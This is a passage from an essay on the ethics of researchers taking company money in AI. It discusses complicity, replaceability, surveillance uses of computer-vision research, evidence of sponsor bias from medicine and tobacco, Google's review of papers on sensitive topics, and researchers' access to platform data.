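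Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Some people can tell themselves for decades that they only work in the lab, and feel no strain. She asks instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the rules and goals of the organisation the job belongs to. Her test gives different results for joint posts and gifts. A professor who spends two days a week as a Meta employee has a role defined by Meta's goals, and can't coherently call those days independent scholarship. A professor who receives a gift from Meta still has only the role defined by the university.

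Some writers on AI use the word "complicit" more loosely than any of these philosophers. In *Ethics Whitepaper*, a guide for people who work with language models, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tell readers who don't reflect on their design decisions that they are "complicit in the avoidable consequences". The advice to reflect is good, but complicity requires someone else's wrongdoing. If nobody else has done wrong, Douglas's term, negligence, fits better.

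### Three cases

University researchers might prove that a general optimisation method reaches a good solution in fewer steps. They might publish a method, with code, for following one person from camera to camera across a city. Or they might work under a sponsored research agreement to improve one video platform's recommendations.

| | Optimisation theorem | Person-tracking method | Recommendation contract |
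|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | None in particular | Surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong | Whatever harm the platform's recommendations already do |
| Closeness to the harm | Many other people's decisions come in between | A buyer only has to adapt the code | The company puts the work straight into its product |
| Size of contribution | A tiny part of any one product | Possibly the central part of a product | Usually a small gain on an existing system |
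| Shared aim | None | None with later users, unless they commissioned it | The researcher and the company both want the system to improve |
| Reversibility | Nobody can withdraw a proof | Nobody can recall published code | The company can switch the change off |
| Alternatives | Other theorems, with similar uses | Other vision problems | Other topics, or the same topic without the company's data |

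A researcher who proves a theorem has very little to answer for. The result might help a hospital and a surveillance firm equally, and the researcher can't help one without helping the other. Kaffee and colleagues cite a legal argument that research shouldn't be forbidden because nobody can predict which advances will have harmful applications, and that argument is strongest for work like this.

Kou and colleagues are less willing to excuse theory. They argue that even purely theoretical papers can make implicit claims about benefits to society, and that authors should state and defend those claims. This seems right for authors who promise such benefits. Someone who tells a funder that faster optimisation will improve cancer diagnosis has claimed to foresee how others will use the theorem, and can't then say that its harmful uses were unimaginable. But if a researcher promises only vague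 benefits, it is hard to say how much of the blame they share.

The person-tracking method is much harder to excuse, because it is designed to follow people. Its author may have had football analysis in mind, but any competent colleague would quickly see that police could use it. Under Lepora and Goodin's account, the author makes a knowing, irreversible and possibly central contribution to whatever wrongs the users commit. Kutz's principle is hard to apply here, because the author and a police force that downloads the code two years later aren't acting together. The principle therefore works well for employees and contractors but doesn't cover much academic work, which is published for strangers to use.

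The author also has choices that the theorist lacks, such as working on tracking cells or wildlife, publishing the idea without the trained model, or giving the code only to people who explain what they want it for. Kaffee and colleagues point out that restricting access also keeps out people with legitimate uses.

The contract raises Kutz's concern most directly, since the researcher and the company are working on the same project. But the researcher is complicit only if the project contributes to a wrong. If the new system gets better at finding a video on how to fix a dishwasher, nobody is wronged. If the company wants people to watch for longer, and has evidence that the extra viewing comes from teenagers who should be asleep, the researcher is knowingly helping with something harmful. Before signing, the researcher can ask what the system is supposed to maximise and what the company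 knows about the results. They can also ask for the project plan to include a measure of harm. The tracking method's author has no comparable chance to influence the people who use it.

Company money therefore increases a researcher's responsibility when it makes them part of a company project. Kutz's argument about Miriam doesn't apply to the gift for the bird migration study, because that study makes sense without reference to the company's goals.

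### "Someone else will do it"

Researchers who accept ethically questionable work often say that refusing would change nothing. This argument depends on their replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if they refused.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. He has small children, his health is poor, and the family depends on his wife's work, which strains them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly.

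A simple calculation shows how much replaceability matters. Suppose that a company has a probability *p* of finding a replacement, and that the replacement would be *e* times as effective as the researcher who refused. Refusing then removes

1 − (*p* × *e*)

of the researcher's expected contribution. If the chance of a replacement is 0.8 and the replacement is 90% as effective, this is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Refusing removes 28% of the contribution, and the other 72% happens anyway.

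How much a refusal reduces the research depends heavily on how likely a replacement is and how productive the replacement would be. If a researcher has a rare skill, the chance of finding a replacement is only 0.3, and the replacement would be 90% as productive, refusing removes 1 − (0.3 × 0.9) = 73% of what the researcher would have contributed. In the case of George, who could refuse to do weapons research, a replacement is certain. If the replacement is 10% more productive than George, the result is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so George's refusal would increase weapons research by a tenth of what he would have contributed.

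Even if the numbers are right, the calculation leaves out delay, which matters if a law to restrict the technology is on its way. It also leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have done. If the replacement gives up a project on hospital scheduling, patients lose something, but if the replacement leaves another surveillance project, that project suffers. Refusal can also influence colleagues. If a well-known professor's refusal persuades enough of them to reduce *p* from 0.8 to 0.6, it removes 46% of the contribution, not 28%. In practice, nobody knows *p* or *e*, and a researcher who wants the grant has a motive to guess high.

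The calculation can also excuse everybody at once. Suppose only ten people could build a system, each could do it alone, and all are willing. Each can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, yet if all ten refused, nobody would build it. Cases like this led Kutz to reject the assumption that accountability requires making a difference. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm on its own. His argument appeals to many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because it lets them criticise the ten without giving up their concern with results.

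Williams's own objection rests on the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about. A utilitarian tells him to set it aside because of what another chemist would do, and so lets that chemist's plans determine what George does with his life. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. On this view, it makes no difference whether refusing would remove 28% of the contribution or nothing at all, because anyone who makes the calculation treats George as just one of the routes by which the research might happen.

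A strong consequentialist reply is that the people whom the weapons might kill don't care who designed them. If George refuses and a keener chemist makes the weapons deadlier, George has left those people in greater danger to avoid making the weapons himself. Consequentialists can also count George's misery, and the bad work he might do as a result, against accepting. Williams anticipated this and thought it missed the point. He argued that if accepting is right, a utilitarian must see George's distress about it as a kind of irrational squeamishness, and has no reason to respect it except as an unpleasant feeling.

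A more promising reply is that a consequentialist can favour refusal as a habit. A profession whose members won't build certain things may do less harm than one whose members each work out that somebody else would build them anyway, particularly since those estimates will often be wrong. Replaceability also excuses little when the harm is serious, because 28% of a very serious harm is still serious. It weakens the reason to refuse but doesn't remove it. For a tracking method that dozens of laboratories could produce, very little of that reason is left, and a researcher who refuses will have to justify it mostly on grounds of integrity.

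The integrity argument depends on a deep commitment, so it gives little guidance to someone mildly uneasy about a contract, and a researcher equally committed to curing a disease could use it to justify taking a company's money. It also gives George no grounds for demanding that his colleagues refuse. George's poverty affects how much blame he deserves if he accepts. Lepora and Goodin would count his choice as less voluntary than a tenured professor's, and the same goes for a doctoral student whose stipend comes from a supervisor's contract.

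### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

The best evidence about how others use researchers' work comes from computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in Nature in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced papers to the patents that cite them. They examined more than 19,000 papers from one leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

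They also examined a random subset of 100 papers and patents in detail by hand, because the wording of the papers often makes it hard to see that they involve people. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, such as their faces, their movements or the inside of their homes. Papers on "object detection", for example, often count humans as objects. Myra Cheng, one of the team, told 404 Media that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences (*How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*).

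Birhane said people generally assume that only a small part of the field is harmful, but the team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works. The 90% figure supports a weaker claim, because it measures how much of the field studies people. Data about humans includes the position of a pedestrian a car must avoid and the gait of a patient learning to walk again, so the figure doesn't show how much of the research helps anyone spy on people.

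The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference published several times as many papers a year by the late 2010s as in the 1990s, so the share must have risen by much less. But recent papers have had less time to be linked to patents, so the rise looks smaller than it will eventually be. The subset is also small. If it contained 100 papers, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which would still be most of the field.

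A patent citation is weak evidence of responsibility in any particular case. Applicants cite papers as background, patent examiners add others, and many patents never become products. A citation shows that someone connected the paper with an invention, but not that the invention needed the paper or that anyone used the invention to do wrong. The study also can't detect police forces or armies that use published code without patenting anything, so it could miss some of the worst uses.

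CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition that gives a different impression of the field. It looked only at papers from 2015 to 2019 on algorithms, such as face recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It warned that only a small segment of computer-vision research may be relevant to any one concern, and noted that people often use these algorithms for harmless things like tagging friends in photographs. A theorem and a tracking method both count as machine-learning research, but it would be a mistake to blame their authors equally.

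Kalluri and colleagues' ranking of institutions is their most relevant finding on whether to take company money. Microsoft produced the most surveillance-related work, followed by Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Large institutions would rank near the top of almost any such list, but four of these five are universities, and the ranking doesn't depend on who paid for the papers. A university that refused all company money could keep its rank by doing the same research on public grants.

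The study does make it harder for vision researchers to claim they didn't know their work could be used for surveillance. Someone who published a tracking method in 1995 could call that a remote possibility, but anyone who publishes one now can look up a count of how often it has happened. Douglas would expect a competent researcher to take that into account. Birhane suggests that vision researchers could refuse surveillance projects for reasons of conscience, protest together to get them cancelled, or switch to studying the ethics of the field.

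### What researchers do about it

Surveys suggest that most language researchers worry about misuse but many do nothing to prevent it. Of the 48 who completed a 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the largest group (31.8%) said they took no steps, and the next largest (22.7%) said they tried to choose topics that seemed hard to misuse. In another 2022 survey, which Kaffee and colleagues cite, 59% of language researchers agreed that it is unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse.

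Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how easily others could misuse the tasks they worked on. The average was 4.3 for applications, 3.2 for machine-learning methods and 2.7 for searching and mining text. This roughly fits the idea that responsibility grows as work gets closer to its use, although some averages may come from as few as three people. Respondents mostly thought about misuse when choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, even though a finished model or dataset exists by then and its dangers are easier to see.

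The sample was small and people chose whether to take part. Another 208 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and most of them stopped after the questions about themselves. Those who finished probably care about dual use more than most, so the true share of researchers who take no steps could well be higher than a third.

Van Miltenburg's survey is smaller still. In October 2024 he sent it to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people who work on software that generates language, and he analysed the 23 replies in January 2025. Only seven respondents said some topics were ethically or legally out of bounds. Their examples included military applications, manipulative text, impersonation and encouraging people to form attachments to AI companions. Van Miltenburg says there can be good reasons to study any of these, with care.

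Two respondents saw no point in the survey. One called it ridiculous to ask about the possible harms of language generation, because anyone with enough imagination can think of harms from matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. That argument is a fair defence of the optimisation theorem but a poor one of a system designed to write persuasive messages. A hammer's maker can't foresee any particular assault, whereas the whole purpose of that system is to persuade people. Another respondent wrote that nobody has to use AI if they don't want to. Van Miltenburg replies that someone who never uses AI can still be scammed by someone who does.

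The survey had 23 replies, too few to show how common any of these opinions is. Respondents also weren't asked whether they worked at a university or a company, so the results give no evidence about whether company ties affect how people see misuse.

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) give a more personal account in *Abstracted Away*. All three are graduate students, at Cornell and Stanford, and they based the paper on 16 hours of recorded conversations about their own experiences. In the first month of their graduate degrees, they read Kalluri and colleagues' study and followed news reports about armies using computer vision. They were working on AI capabilities at the time and began to worry that improving AI would require complicity. They decided not to set ethics aside for particular topics or collaborators, although they knew that setting ethics aside would make some academic careers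 easier.

Senior researchers advised Raman and colleagues to build "ethical" versions of the same technologies. Raman and colleagues took this to mean that the technologies were coming anyway, which is the replaceability argument again. Some senior researchers also warned them about becoming merely the "ethics person" in their area. They don't describe turning down a specific project or grant, and they left out identifying details to protect people's privacy. Their paper is good evidence of the pressures on students who have doubts, but it can't show how many students share those doubts or how refusing would affect them. Raman and colleagues recommend acting in groups, because it is harder to retaliate against several students than against one.

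Joseph Redmon gave up much more. As a doctoral student at the University of Washington, Redmon created YOLO, a fast and widely used program for finding objects, including people, in images and video. In the 2018 paper on its third version, Redmon and co-author Ali Farhadi joked that the technology must be in good hands, since so many vision researchers worked at Google and Facebook and the other big funder was the military. A footnote disclosed that Google and the US Office of Naval Research funded the author.

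In February 2020, Redmon said on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He said that for most of graduate school he had believed science was apolitical and research was good whatever its subject.

Two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released a fourth version of YOLO, which they reported was 10% more accurate than Redmon's last version and 12% faster. Redmon's departure therefore probably did little to slow the technology down. It may have done more to get other researchers talking about their own work, but nobody has measured that. The versions he had already released stayed in use, and he could not withdraw them.

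## Whether company money changes what researchers study and find

Google and the US Office of Naval Research helped pay for Redmon's work on YOLO, and nobody has suggested that either funder distorted its reported speed or accuracy. Anyone could download the program and time it, but it is much harder to tell whether the money affected his choice to work on fast object detection.

Company money could bias findings, so that a study gives a slanted answer to its question. It could also bias the choice of topics, so that researchers mostly ask questions that suit their funders, even though every study may be right. Rerunning an experiment can expose a slanted answer, but nobody can learn from published papers what a study would have shown if it was never done for lack of funding.

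### How companies influence research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, describes several ways, most involving no fraud, that companies can influence what the public learns about their products.

A company can leave its own research unpublished. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children, including those using its virtual-reality headsets. They said Meta had deleted evidence of harm and its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. If the lawyers did give that advice, some of the evidence was never collected and could not be leaked.

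A company can also publish only the studies that turned out well. In 2023, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook acted during the protests of 2020, when hate speech was peaking on all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. They know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they suspect that the company tried other measures first. Their guess matters because, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 40 useless measures will seem to reduce hate speech by luck, and readers who see only the study of that measure can't tell that it doesn't work.

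The design of a study can also favour a company, because the company can choose which of several accurate figures to measure. Twitter, now X, tested whether notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts by measuring how much sharing fell after a note appeared. Suppose a post would be shared 1,000 times without a note, and 800 of those shares happen before the note appears. If the note halves the remaining shares, sharing after the note falls by 50%, but total sharing falls by only 10%.

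Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when looking for benefits to well-being, while a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election used a strict one when looking for harm. This contrast is weaker evidence, because the papers are fourteen years apart and the strict threshold was good practice.

Companies can also influence what gets studied by choosing whom to fund, even if researchers don't slant their work. Google, Facebook and Twitter have all funded or assisted research on "nudges", which are mostly labels that discourage people from sharing misleading posts. A company can add a label without changing how its feed works, so it has more reason to fund research on labels than on redesigning the feed.

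Finally, research can shift blame from a product to its users. A 2015 study by Facebook's own researchers concluded that people's choices did more than the company's algorithm to limit how much news they saw from the other political side. By the study's own figures, this was true only for conservatives. The algorithm reduced their exposure by about 5%, while their choices of what to click reduced it by 17%. For liberals, the figures were 8% and 6%. Such research can help a company even when it is correct. Inactivity does cause obesity, for example, and Coca-Cola has funded research on how it does so.

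Turning down a grant doesn't stop a company from withholding its own studies or publishing only the favorable ones. Refusing matters mainly because companies can influence which causes of harm researchers study by choosing whom to fund.

### Industrial selection

Companies can bias a field by choosing which researchers to fund, even if their money never changes anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard suggested that suppressing these heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could also threaten patients' lives. His group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, judged them by whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks.

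Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick test. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and the drugs may have killed tens of thousands of people. Morganroth had used the same method before he took company money, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views.

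Holman and Bruner then built a computer model of 20 scientists who have to work out whether a drug is better than no treatment. It works like this:

1. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it.
2. Each scientist has a method that shifts these rates up or down by a random amount, so some methods make the drug look better than it is.
3. In each round, every scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think is better, shares the results and updates their beliefs.
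4. Occasionally a scientist leaves. The newcomer copies the method of someone already there, and is more likely to copy a scientist who runs more trials.
5. A company gives extra trials to any scientist whose method makes the drug's success rate look at least three percentage points too high.

In a model where scientists run 75 trials a round, one who gets company money for another 100 is 2.3 times as likely as an unfunded colleague to train the next newcomer. Company money makes the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and more money makes this worse. It has no such effect when everyone uses the same method, because the company then can't choose whom to fund by their method.

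As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 labs each publish one paper on whether a product is harmful. Half use a lenient method and find harm 20% of the time, and half use a strict method and find it 60% of the time. Suppose also that company money doubles a lab's output.

| Who takes company money | Lenient papers reporting harm | Strict papers reporting harm | Share of all papers |
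|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Lenient labs only | 20 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| Every lab | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |

If the company funds only the lenient labs, the share of papers that report harm falls from 40% to 33%, although no lab has changed its conduct. If new researchers then adopt each method in proportion to the papers it produces, as in Holman and Bruner's model, two-thirds of the next generation will use the lenient method, and the share of papers that report harm will stay at 33% even if the company stops paying.

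Public funding doesn't necessarily correct this. In the model, a public agency that funded the most productive scientists made the problem worse, because company money had already made its recipients look more productive. The agency helped only if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that a real company can't know in advance how each scientist's method will turn out. In their model of 100 scientists, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results it pays for. It could still keep the group from agreeing on the truth, and did so more easily when methods varied more. A second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted much of the effect. But the model lets only funded scientists produce results, so it probably exaggerates what a company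 can do in a field with plenty of other funding.

Both models show that selection could bias a field, but not that it has biased machine learning. The danger is greatest where researchers disagree about how to measure something, such as the harm a recommendation system does to its users. If researchers all use the same test, a company has much less to choose between.

### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

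The best evidence that sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rates that evidence as low quality. There was too little evidence on side effects to draw a conclusion.

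The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Checking a sponsored study's methods therefore isn't enough to rule out the sponsor's influence.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that sponsors simply test better drugs. A drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker paid for the trial, according to Drug Discovery News. Oostrom found that unpublished trials explained an important part of the difference, and that registering trials in advance may help reduce it.

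In one of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that only its maker funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with just three trials in the second group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The 49% figure is better evidence because it draws on many drugs.

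The gap was far larger for tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Reviewers with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The odds ratio, after allowing for differences such as the quality of the reviews, was 88. It is much larger than seven because odds rise steeply as a percentage gets close to 100.

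Studies of e-cigarettes show a similar split. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. The second percentage may rest on very few studies, since one in 13 is 7.7%.

### How far this applies to machine learning

In much company-funded machine-learning research, the sponsor mostly wants accurate results. Google, for example, seldom has a stake in which of two training methods a professor finds to be faster, and it would waste money if it adopted the slower one. A drug company, by contrast, has a stake in its trial's result because it sells the product being tested.

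Machine-learning results are also easier to check. Many are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. If the code, model and data are public, a doctoral student may be able to repeat the test in an afternoon, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years. A professor who invented a score to please a sponsor would therefore run a big risk of being caught.

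But rerunning a test checks only the score, not the choices behind it. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one but wins on 10 of 20 benchmarks by chance. A paper that reports only those 10 will pass every rerun. Researchers can also spend weeks adjusting their own method while running its rival on default settings. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto list a similar practice, comparing a new drug with the wrong dose of an old one, among the hidden sources of bias in drug research. Machine-learning researchers also report only their wins and neglect to tune rival methods when they have no company money, because they want their own methods to win.

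The medical evidence therefore applies most directly to studies of how a company's product affects people. If a company funds research on whether its feed makes teenagers unhappy, it has a stake in the answer, and outsiders usually can't repeat the experiment. For public benchmarks, the evidence is a reason to check the comparisons and the wording of the conclusions carefully, but little reason to doubt the scores. Tests of a company's private model fall between these two cases, because outsiders can often put the same questions to the model, but the company can change or withdraw it.

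Barnes and Bero's result is most relevant to survey articles, position papers and policy reports about whether AI harms people. Such work depends on how the writer weighs other people's studies, and nobody can check that judgment by rerunning code. The effect they found in tobacco research is probably not the same size in AI research, since nobody has shown that technology companies recruit friendly scientists as deliberately as tobacco companies did.

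### Google's instruction to strike a positive tone

The clearest direct evidence in AI is about the wording of papers by a company's own staff. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual checks on research papers. Three employees said the review had started that June. The topics included face analysis, the classification of people by race, gender or politics, bias in Google's own services, and systems that recommend content.

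Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told the authors to strike a positive tone, but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. An earlier draft mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, and raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper said instead that they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

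Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. A draft explained that this might break copyright or European privacy law, but the researchers removed that passage. Google still published the finding itself, even though it was unflattering. Cochrane found a similar pattern in medicine, where the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less well than those of other studies.

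Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google had gone through the sensitive topics review. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish work on the harms of language models, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google executives later told staff they would change the review process, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

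These cases show that a company can change what its employees publish. That matters for academics who hold joint appointments or write papers with company employees, but much less for those who only accept gifts.

### What AI researchers study

Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of many funded and unfunded AI papers on the same questions, as Cochrane did for medicine. Gnewuch and Ruas, for instance, compared citations. Anyone who tried would also struggle to tell which papers were funded. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Some of those people may not have published any funded work yet. But if researchers count papers with undeclared company funding as unfunded, the two groups will look more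 alike than they are.

There is more evidence about what researchers study than about what they find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from companies and universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine. Universities produced about 2.5 papers for every company paper overall, but more than six for every company paper on medical uses (57 to 9).

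That gap doesn't appear on behavioural topics, where 16 papers came from academia and 6 from companies, close to the usual ratio. None of the 22 covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI, so university researchers had neglected these risks too. The study sorts papers by the researchers' employer, so companies may have funded many of its academic papers.

The contrast is sharper in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds company ties concentrated in work on why people share misinformation and scarce in work on how platforms behave. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users, but also if they had the data for studying why people share misinformation and gave it to researchers.

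Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues make the broadest claim about topics, that companies have steered the whole field towards ever larger, general-purpose models. Their paper is a review and doesn't measure this influence. As with Whittaker's similar argument, large models may have spread because they worked. Grants may also matter less than jobs, because a student who hopes to work at Google has good reason to study what Google builds, even on a public stipend. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite figures that put the share of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities going into industry at 21% in 2004 and 70% in 2020.

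### People who already agreed

Defenders of company funding can explain most of this evidence without supposing that money changes researchers. Companies look for good researchers interested in the same problems, and researchers apply for grants that suit them. Companies also like to fund people who are already prominent, which can explain why funded papers get more citations. It doesn't explain why funded studies favour the sponsor, unless prominent researchers already favoured the sponsor before they were funded.

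Funded and unfunded labs can report different results because companies fund researchers who already agree with them. In the example with 100 labs, the funded labs report harm in 20% of their papers and the unfunded labs in 60%. The money changed nobody's methods, but someone who compared the two groups might conclude that it had cut reports of harm by two-thirds. Even Oostrom's comparison, which holds the drugs constant, can't completely rule this out, because the sponsors may have chosen researchers whose methods favoured them.

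This defends the researchers better than it defends the funding, because the published evidence as a whole can still be lopsided.

Companies that choose researchers for their views can also put pressure on them to keep those views. The companies had chosen Winkle this way, but they cancelled his contracts after he found that the heart drugs could have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously. Other cardiologists, including those who had sincerely agreed with the companies until then, could see that they might lose their contracts if they did the same.

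If only a company's critics refuse its money, they can bias the published findings even when the company offers money to every lab. Suppose the company in the example makes an offer to all 100 labs. If they all accept, 40% of papers still report harm. If the strict labs refuse on principle and the lenient ones accept, the share falls to 33%, the same as if the company had funded only the lenient labs. The strict labs may still be right to refuse, because readers will trust their work more, and a company may never have offered them anything. But to prevent the bias, either the lenient labs have to refuse too or the strict labs need money from somewhere else.

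### A study that could settle it

A lottery could separate the effect of company money from the effect of the company's choice of whom to fund. Suppose a company pays for a programme of research on its products' effects, and an independent panel rejects weak proposals until 400 labs are left. The company gives the panel a sealed list of the 200 labs it would have chosen. The panel then draws 100 winners at random from that list and 100 from the other 200. All 400 labs register their planned studies in advance, so the panel can count unpublished results. Some years later, reviewers who don't know which labs won record what each lab studied and what it concluded.

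Suppose a company picked a shortlist of labs and a lottery decided which of them it funded. If the funded labs then studied safer topics or reported less harm than the shortlisted labs that lost the lottery, the money changed what researchers did. If the labs that lost still reported less harm than labs the company hadn't shortlisted, the company was selecting researchers who already suited it. Both could be true, and the two comparisons would show how large each effect was.

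The programme would have to be big. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of papers that report harm, the panel would need about 350 papers from winners and 350 from losers, or nearly two from each lab. A fall from 40% to 20% would need only about 80 from each group. The study might still underestimate the effect, because a lab that lost the draw could soften its criticism of the company in the hope of winning the next one. The company would also have to share its list and let other people publish the results. A public funder could make both a condition of any joint programme like the one the NSF ran with Amazon.

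## Whether companies' products can be studied with their permission

Researchers who refuse a company's money may still need its help. To find out whether a social media feed makes people angrier, they need to know what it showed each person, and ideally they would change the feed for only some people. The company can do both easily, while outsiders usually need its permission.

Permission used to be easier to get. Until the mid-2010s, most social media companies let researchers collect data through APIs, which allow one program to request data from another. Many companies restricted access after news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users without proper consent. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, so it had good reason to be careful. Later restrictions are harder to explain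 by privacy alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

Companies that grant access also set its terms. *Investigating Facebook* (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy, 2021) reports that Orestis Papakyriakopoulos of Princeton applied for Facebook's data on political advertising in March 2021, but withdrew when he saw that the contract let Facebook review drafts for "confidential information". He asked what that phrase covered and got no answer. Facebook later said that a newer tool for public data didn't require this contract.

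Even routine terms can bias results. API terms often require researchers to delete any post the company has removed. If users see 100 abusive posts and the company later deletes 60 of them, a researcher who follows the rule can report only 40.

### Social Science One

In 2018, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One as a broker between Facebook and academics. The organization would choose the researchers, and Facebook would supply data without any right to approve their findings. King and Persily expected to release the first dataset in about two months. By their account, it took twenty, and they spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy and waiting for it to build secure systems.

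Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its FTC settlement prevented it from sharing data about individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that they would not have to pay the fine if they were wrong. The two sides settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can work out what a particular person did. The dataset covered 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times, and showed what kinds of people had viewed, clicked or shared them. The noise made estimates less certain and hid small groups.

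In September 2021 Facebook announced that a dataset it gave researchers had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning it couldn't detect. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the error when he compared the dataset with a public report on Facebook's most popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Without that report, the error might have lasted much longer, because outsiders had little else to check the data against.

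The error made Facebook look worse in the one published result that its authors rechecked in detail. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that fake news got 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. In a separate, representative sample of Facebook use, the figure was 2.5%. The dataset exaggerated the problem because it included only widely shared links, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly. The correction didn't change their main conclusion.

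So there is little reason to think that Facebook falsified the data to protect itself. But an honest mistake can waste years of a researcher's work, and the company has less incentive than the researcher to look for it.

### The NYU Ad Observatory

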